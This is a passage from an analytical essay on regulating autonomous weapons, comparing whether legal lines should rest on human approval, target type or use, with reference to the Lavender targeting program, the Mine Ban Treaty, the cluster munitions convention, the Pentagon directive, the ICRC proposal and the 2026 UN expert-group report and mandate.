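Wood and colleagues attribute part of the difference to will-offloading, Wood's earlier idea that people may let a program's recommendations replace their own judgement. An officer who launches a Harpy must at least decide for herself that the radars in an area are worth destroying, while someone who approves a name from a list may not have made a comparable decision.

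Relying on someone else's judgement isn't always wrong. Officers regularly attack targets that a scout or an analyst has identified, but they can ask the analyst for her evidence, and they may know from experience how often she is right. An officer who sees only a high score can do neither. If the officer knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong, she still needs a way to find out whether this is one of them.

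Someone who holds the autonomy view can also condemn the reported use of Lavender, because spending 20 seconds confirming someone's sex is hardly judging that this person should be attacked. Requiring that judgement seems a better version of the view than requiring only that somebody approve. But the objection then no longer applies only to autonomous weapons, since an officer who signed a list from human analysts without reading it would also fail the requirement. Defenders of this version also have to say how much judgement is enough, which depends at least partly on the target, the evidence and the time available.

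### When people stop an attack

The best-known example of human restraint is the Soviet officer Petrov's response to the false alarm of 1983. But people don't always show such restraint. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people (Scharre, *Army of None*, 2018).

People can also reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed otherwise.

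Nobody can tell from these cases how often human approval prevents a wrongful attack, because a shootdown leads to an inquiry while an operator's decision not to fire may leave only a log entry. The well-known failures therefore probably make approval look less useful than it is. The experiments don't have this problem, and in them most people resisted wrong advice that they could check, though they were only looking at pictures in a survey.

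To use invented figures, suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly. A hurried reviewer stops 5 of the 100 wrong strikes and none of the 900 right ones. A careful reviewer stops 70 of the wrong strikes, but also 90 of the right ones.

| Arrangement | Wrongful strikes | Correct strikes |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 900 |
| Hurried review | 95 | 900 |
| Careful review | 30 | 810 |
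| Hurried review, with the program set to recommend 1,500 targets, 300 of them wrongly | 285 | 1,200 |

Hurried review is slightly better than none if nothing else changes. But the army might loosen the program's settings because it expects a person to catch the mistakes. In the last row, wrongful strikes nearly triple even though a person approves every strike. Cursory approval can do harm by making people comfortable with worse software or more dangerous missions.

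To be careful in this sense, a reviewer needs information that the program didn't use, or at least the evidence behind its recommendation. She also needs enough time to examine it, and superiors who won't punish her for refusing. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and hardly any independent information. According to the officers, Lavender's reviewers could have had more time and information, but the army didn't ask them to use either.

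### Better judgement or less of it

Supporters of the autonomy view can accept all this and still say that armies should improve human judgement. If a doctor signs prescriptions without reading them, the hospital should make her read them, not let the computer prescribe. The Defense Science Board drew a similar conclusion from the Patriot shootdowns and recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to make this possible.

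Some evidence suggests that this can work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts the Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis, which is also highly automated. The army's procedures encouraged crews to trust the system, while the navy's encouraged them to use their own judgement. The Vincennes shows that the navy's approach can fail too, but the comparison suggests that armed forces can choose how much their crews defer to a machine. The cadets' results also suggest this, if training was the cause.

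Hawley is less optimistic. After 2003 the army began to teach Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications, but it didn't make the training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in later tests. He thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. This objection is strongest against putting a person on the loop, because someone who only watches loses practice and may not understand the situation when she has to step in. Someone who must decide each time is more likely to stay involved, though not if she must make hundreds of decisions an hour.

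He also accepts that crews sometimes trust a machine too little. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, people who insist on approving each interception may be too slow to stop them all. But the autonomy view has the least reason to demand approval when the targets are missiles. A decision about a person on a target list can usually wait longer than one about an incoming missile, so an army that spends only seconds on each name can't often blame a lack of time.

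## Drawing the legal line by autonomy or by type and use

A treaty that required a person to approve every attack would forbid the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun, which hardly anyone objects to, but permit a strike on a man whose name an operator had approved in 20 seconds. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it forbids things that don't cause the problem it was written for, and under-inclusive if it permits things that do. Most rules are a little of both. A speed limit is useful even though it restricts some careful drivers and allows some dangerous ones. But states can refuse to join a weapons treaty, so forbidding weapons that don't cause the problem may drive away the states the treaty most needs.

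### Three possible bans

Anyone who wants to ban weapons based on their autonomy has to decide how much human involvement to require. A strict ban would require a person to approve each attack. A weaker ban would forbid only off-the-loop weapons, which no one can override. Another option is to forbid autonomous weapons that target people and leave the rest to other rules.

The table applies these bans to the five test weapons and to a remotely piloted drone whose operator kills a farmer because an analyst misread the intelligence. "Permitted" means only that the ban doesn't forbid the attack; the general law of war might still forbid it.

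| Case | A person must approve each attack | A person must be able to override | No autonomous attacks on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Forbidden | Permitted if the override works | Permitted |
| Harpy | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Anti-tank munition | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Anti-personnel mine | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| People-hunting quadcopter | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
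| Remotely piloted strike on bad intelligence | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

It is hard to say whether the Phalanx's override works. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so if four arrive together, the operator has two and a half seconds for each. If lawyers accept that as an override, the weaker ban changes nothing for this gun; otherwise, the ship loses its defence. The drafters could exempt weapons that fire only at missiles, which seems sensible, but then the treaty would depend partly on the target. Owners of the Harpy would soon ask for the same exemption for weapons that attack radar dishes.

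Supporters of a ban can fairly reply, about the strike on the farmer, that the law already forbids careless attacks and that a treaty on one kind of weapon needn't prevent every wrongful killing. The ban on poison gas, for example, doesn't stop armies from bombing cities. But the gap matters more if the ban pushes armies towards methods it doesn't cover. An army that had to give up the autonomous Harpy might shell the hill where the radar stands, or keep the drone and have a hurried operator approve each attack.

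### Is human control a ban in disguise?

When Richard Moyes introduced the idea of meaningful human control, he asked for control "over individual attacks". Wood calls some versions of this demand "bans in disguise", because they implicitly require that nobody ever use an autonomous weapon autonomously. Requiring a person to control each attack as it happens would rule out off-the-loop weapons, however tightly their users limit the area, time and target.

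Moyes openly wanted the definition of control to be the focus of "efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons". The charge of disguising a ban is fairer against someone who offers the same requirement as a moderate alternative to prohibition.

What the requirement forbids also depends on what counts as an individual attack. Military lawyers often treat an operation with several strikes as one attack. On that reading, an officer who sends a munition into a valley for ten minutes, knowing what is there, might control the attack even though she never picks the tank. If every impact is a separate attack, she doesn't control the attack on the tank. The requirement could therefore permit or forbid the anti-tank munition and the Harpy, depending on the reading.

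Existing law might already contain an implicit ban of this kind. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object the weapon is about to hit. An officer who sends a weapon to find members of a category therefore can't completely fulfil the duty when she activates it, whereas the ICRC wants her to settle the legal questions by then. If Sari is right and only people may verify targets, such weapons are already unlawful when nobody can intervene after launch. But Sari divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and singling out the particular target, and then examines how officers and machines share this work. Whether the law contains an implicit ban depends on how much of the work it allows machines to do.

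The campaigners openly call for human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the "need for meaningful human control is urgent". But the campaigners don't seem to want a ban on everything that meets the standard definition. In comments on a UN draft, Stop Killer Robots contrasted "simpler, deterministic" autonomous weapons with more complex ones, "many of which we believe could not be subject to meaningful human control". It doubted that simulations could reliably test the complex ones. This objection is to a kind of software and implies that people could control some of the simpler weapons.

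Many states support a similar two-tier approach. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a Swiss delegate described it as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". Wood's charge applies to such a treaty only if the rules for the permitted weapons also require control of each strike.

Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the principle of distinction limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but can't support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. Even if he is right, supporters of a ban could give other reasons for it, such as the danger of mass killing.

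### The case for a simple line

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that both sides in a war can recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would start an argument about how much, where and against whom. Someone might say the same about autonomous weapons, since a rule that no weapon may attack without human approval leaves little to dispute.

Exceptions also tend to grow. A 1996 protocol on mines defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person is near or touches it. Critics worried that an army could keep a mine that kills people by saying its main purpose was something else. When states drafted the Mine Ban Treaty a year later, they left out "primarily".

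An exemption for missile defence could stretch in the same way. A navy might give its anti-missile gun new software to fire at drones, then at small unmanned boats, and finally at boats with people in them, and each change would look like a modest extension of the last. Rules about context are even easier to stretch, because an officer who let a weapon search for eight hours can usually say that the mission needed it.

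O'Connell argues in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that a learning algorithm can supersede any restrictions in a weapon's original programming. If so, an officer's limits on time and place might not hold. But this problem arises only in weapons whose software can change those limits during use, and a narrower ban on such software would address it.

Wood assumes that armies act in good faith and says that if they don't, no rules will matter. That overlooks the people a simple line helps most, officers who intend to obey the law but may interpret a vague exception generously because their soldiers are in danger. They are less likely to persuade themselves that a flat prohibition doesn't apply.

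All this supports a simple line, but not necessarily one based on autonomy. "No autonomous weapons against people" is about as short as "no attack without human approval", and it would require much less change from the world's navies. According to Sari, the Phalanx entered service in 1980, and more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted it. A taboo works because people are shocked when someone breaks it, so it is hard to see how one could develop around something that so many navies have long had on their ships.

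A taboo against autonomous attacks on people has a better chance. When newspapers reported that the Kargu-2 might have hunted soldiers in Libya, its manufacturer insisted that a human operator carries out its strikes. The company probably expected its customers or the public to object to autonomous strikes.

### What inspectors could check

Whether a drone needs an operator's approval depends on its software. An inspector could test a drone at a depot and find that it waits for approval before it dives. The army could remove that step from every drone there with an update the next morning. Many armies would also refuse to show inspectors their code. Turkey said for the record in September 2026 that the UN expert group's report shouldn't require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

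A strike leaves little evidence of autonomy, because the damage looks the same whether a person or the weapon chose the target. That is why the UN's experts in Libya could describe how the drones were programmed without establishing which mode they had flown in.

Rules about use are no easier to check than rules about autonomy, so the difficulty of checking is not a reason to prefer them. An outsider would need the mission plan and the weapon's log to find out whether an army kept a weapon away from farms or switched it off after an hour. Armies guard these records as closely as their code, and could falsify them.

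A ban on targeting people has part of the same problem, since the target profile is also software. But the hardware is better evidence of the intended target. A drone with a three-gram charge is useless against a tank, so an army with a million of them would struggle to deny that they were meant for people. Investigators who find soldiers killed one at a time in an open field, with no vehicle or radar nearby, can also infer that the attacker was aiming at people. They still can't tell whether a pilot aimed the weapon, which would make the attack legal under this ban.

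Armies could keep a tamper-resistant record of each approval, search area and match, and show it to investigators after a suspicious strike. This would help enforce any of the three bans, but it would do little against a government determined to cheat, which could say the record was lost with the drone.

A treaty can be useful even if compliance is poorly verified. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without creating an inspection system. Nobody routinely verifies compliance with the proportionality rule, yet it affects what armies teach their officers and what lawyers tell commanders.

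The more an army could gain by cheating on a ban, the more verification the ban needs. Secretly keeping a few thousand anti-personnel mines would give an army little advantage over its rival, but secretly letting its swarms react without approval might win it a battle in seconds. The rival would therefore want firm assurance before giving up the same ability. This makes verification a more serious obstacle to a ban on all off-the-loop weapons than to one that covers only attacks on people, although swarms that hunt infantry could also give a cheater a large advantage.

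### The Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 already bans one crude autonomous weapon, the anti-personnel mine. Its members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, which the treaty defines as mines designed to explode because of the "presence, proximity or contact of a person".

The Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine depends partly on autonomy. A Claymore is a small mine that sprays steel balls in one direction. A soldier may legally set one off by hand when he sees the enemy coming. If he connects it to a tripwire, it becomes an anti-personnel mine and the treaty forbids it, even though it may fire the same steel balls at the same people. Of the rules now in force, this is perhaps the closest to the autonomy view.

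But an anti-vehicle mine also explodes without a human decision, and the treaty doesn't ban it. The treaty forbids the combination of an autonomous trigger and a human target. States' main reason for adopting it was that mines were killing and maiming civilians, often years after the fighting had ended, not a belief that a person should decide on each death. So the treaty shows that states can draft a ban on this combination, but not that they accept the autonomy view.

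The treaty has about 160 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. So a simple legal line doesn't always hold when a government feels threatened. But these governments had to announce their withdrawal and defend it in public. If the treaty had been full of exceptions, they might have stayed in and reinterpreted one.

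### The Convention on Cluster Munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. Older types spread dozens or hundreds of them over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans most of these weapons but exempts a munition that has all of the following features:

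- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".
- Each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions, which descend by parachute while their sensors scan the ground. If a submunition identifies something as an armoured vehicle, it fires at it. Nobody approves the particular vehicle or can stop the submunition after the gun has fired. The shell is an autonomous weapon under the standard definition, and the convention exempts it partly because its sensors pick out a target.

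This is a problem for a ban based only on autonomy. The older submunitions explode where they land, whatever is there, while the newer ones search for a vehicle. Replacing the older kind with one that selects a target can make civilians safer. But the convention doesn't require the sensor to distinguish a tank from a tractor, so an exempt shell could still be a bad choice for a farming district.

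The exemption also shows that exceptions can be precise. Inspectors can count and weigh submunitions, and engineers can test whether they destroy themselves. A weapon needs all five features to qualify, so a sophisticated sensor alone doesn't exempt one that scatters 200 bomblets. The drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could copy this method and exempt missile-defence guns only if, say, they are fixed to a crewed ship or a base, can't fire at anything slower than a set speed, and have an operator who can switch them off. The speed limit would again be set in software, but a crew could demonstrate it on a test range.

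### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. Among other things, they check that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement and that testing has shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

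Several kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of jamming

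The Phalanx falls under the second exemption. A new Harpy and the people-hunting quadcopter would both need the review, but officials could approve either. The directive doesn't cover mines. So the Pentagon uses autonomy to decide which weapons deserve attention, then exempts some of them from review based on their targets and how the armed forces use them.

This seems a reasonable way to sort weapons for review, since a mistaken classification takes up some officials' time but doesn't remove a ship's defences. But how well it protects people depends on how well the reviewers do their job, and a government can rewrite its own directive at any time. In a draft dated 3 November 2026, two months after Trump's deadline for an update, Lundgren and Wood still cited the 2023 version for the Pentagon's definition.

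### The Red Cross proposal

The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting the targets, area, duration and number of strikes, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and requiring a person to supervise them and be able to intervene.

The ban on targeting people in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) borrows from the Mine Ban Treaty. It covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and adds any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way. The addition is presumably meant for weapons like the quadcopter, which searches for its victims rather than waiting for them to trigger it as a mine does.

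A drone that homes in on the radar reflection of rifles might still escape the ban, since its target profile describes metal rather than people. The proposal also covers weapons "used in such a manner" that people trigger them, and one could argue that this includes the drone, because targeting rifles means targeting the people who hold them. It would be better for the proposal to cover such weapons explicitly.

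The ICRC gives three reasons for the ban, and none of them requires the autonomy view:

- It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers.
- Police forces might start to use them, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary.
- Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them.

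The last two are good reasons to ban a weapon even if a careful army could use it lawfully. They also help answer Wood's example of the command centre, where a quadcopter that attacks people would kill fewer cleaners than a bomb. The ban would sometimes forbid the less harmful attack, but the ICRC could reply that a weapon available for that mission would also be available for many worse ones. The strength of this reply depends on how common missions like Wood's are, and nobody seems to know.

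The ICRC also proposes that armies use autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. That would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, which may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. This limit reduces the danger of a long search without requiring anyone to guess how long a search can safely last.

Of the five test weapons, the ICRC's proposal would ban the mine and the quadcopter and allow the other three with restrictions. That result fits the evidence about errors fairly well, but it is a problem for supporters of the autonomy view. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's law blog, calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but the principle in its title would also count against the anti-tank munition, which kills the crew without anyone having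 chosen that tank.

### The UN expert group's definition

On 4 September 2026 the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and fatally engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood it. According to the UN transcript, he said that a weapon's purpose or primary function doesn't matter, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. The drafters of the Mine Ban Treaty closed a similar loophole by dropping the word "primarily".

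He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it would be just as hard to apply to tanks that have scattered from their formation.

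If autonomous weapons are defined by what they are capable of, investigators don't need to know which mode a weapon used on a given day. The Kargu-2, for example, would count if it has an autonomous mode. But the definition would also include drones that pilots nearly always fly by hand. It is also unclear whether a camera drone is "capable" of autonomous attack if it needs only a software update to do it.

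Sari (2026), in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thinks the definition may cover even more than that. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, meaning parts the weapon needs to work. Under that wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery wasn't part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording might make it harder to exclude equipment that merely operates together with a weapon. In a network, one sensor may spot the target today and another tomorrow, and Sari worries that states might have to review each one as part of a weapon. The chair said that the new wording means essentially the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

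Despite this breadth, the definition probably leaves out the reported use of Lavender. SIPRI observed that an earlier draft wouldn't cover software that only helps people choose targets. The final wording seems to exclude such software too, because a person who approves each name has intervened, even if each approval takes only 20 seconds.

### What the experts removed

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, contained many of the limits that supporters of the system-and-context view would want. Under the draft, states were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out on its own. The weapon was not to change its mission significantly through real-time learning, and its users had to be able to deactivate it in time or fit it with a disabling mechanism. The draft also restricted these weapons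 to military objects within a defined perimeter.

By August 2026 the text no longer included the restriction on targets. The ICRC complained that this omission and the lack of a ban on targeting people significantly weakened it. In the final week, the chair also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that can't comply with the law. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.

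According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A few weeks earlier, the ICRC had called the requirements on predictability and reliability essential. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and others for insisting on changes to provisions that most states supported.

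The report's remaining text is still useful. It affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and it restricts weapons that can't comply. But states disagree about whether this adds anything. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant direct control over a weapon. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a later meeting, Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise control. Austria regretted that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

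### What each text regulates

Lundgren and Wood add conditions to a broad base definition, a method that helps to compare these texts. The conditions might specify whether the weapon targets people or objects, whether its designers meant it to be lethal, whether it is defensive, or whether it learns. Described this way, each text regulates a different subset of the weapons that the base definition covers.

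| Text | Conditions added to the base definition | What the text demands |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Is a mine and responds to a person | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer |
| Pentagon directive (2023) | Is not a mine and has no exemption for supervised defence or non-lethal force against objects | Senior review |
| ICRC, first ban | Has effects that nobody can adequately predict | No development or use |
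| ICRC, second ban | Targets people | No development or use |
| ICRC, further limits | Targets objects and is predictable | Only military objectives by nature, with limits on place, time and supervision |
| UN experts' report (2026) | Is capable of killing | Compliance with the law of war, with human judgement and control |

The UN report adds only one condition, so it covers the most weapons, but it also requires the least. The two are probably linked, because governments will accept a broad definition more readily if it only requires them to obey laws they already accept. The Mine Ban Treaty could require complete abolition because it covered only one kind of weapon.

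Lundgren and Wood complain that the UN definition covers missile interceptors. This matters little for now, since nobody objects to requiring a missile-defence gun to comply with the law of war. It would matter a great deal if negotiators later attached a ban to paragraph 25, because the ban would include the Phalanx. They could avoid this by keeping the broad definition for the general rules and limiting any prohibition to weapons that target people or can't be predicted. Lundgren and Wood take no position on which weapons states should ban, but their method makes it easier to see what a proposed ban would cover.

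None of these conditions would cover Lavender, because it doesn't engage targets and so doesn't meet the base definition. States that want to regulate such software will need a separate rule about how people verify targets.

### The November 2026 mandate

Member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. According to the legal news service Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so these objections prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

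On 21 November the states instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

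The mandate leaves open whether to draw the line by autonomy, by target or by use. The need for consensus will probably lead to general wording, since the chair has already had to delete or soften several of the more specific rules to get agreement. The two-tier approach could survive, but its first tier might prohibit only weapons that are already illegal.

States that want more could negotiate elsewhere. Governments that lost patience with this same forum wrote both the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions without the countries that objected. Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive, and a treaty without the major military powers wouldn't bind the armies most likely to use large numbers of these weapons. At best, some of those powers might follow it without joining. That seems more likely with a ban on autonomous attacks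 on people than with one on all off-the-loop weapons, because they could comply with the narrower ban and still keep their missile defences and radar-hunting drones.
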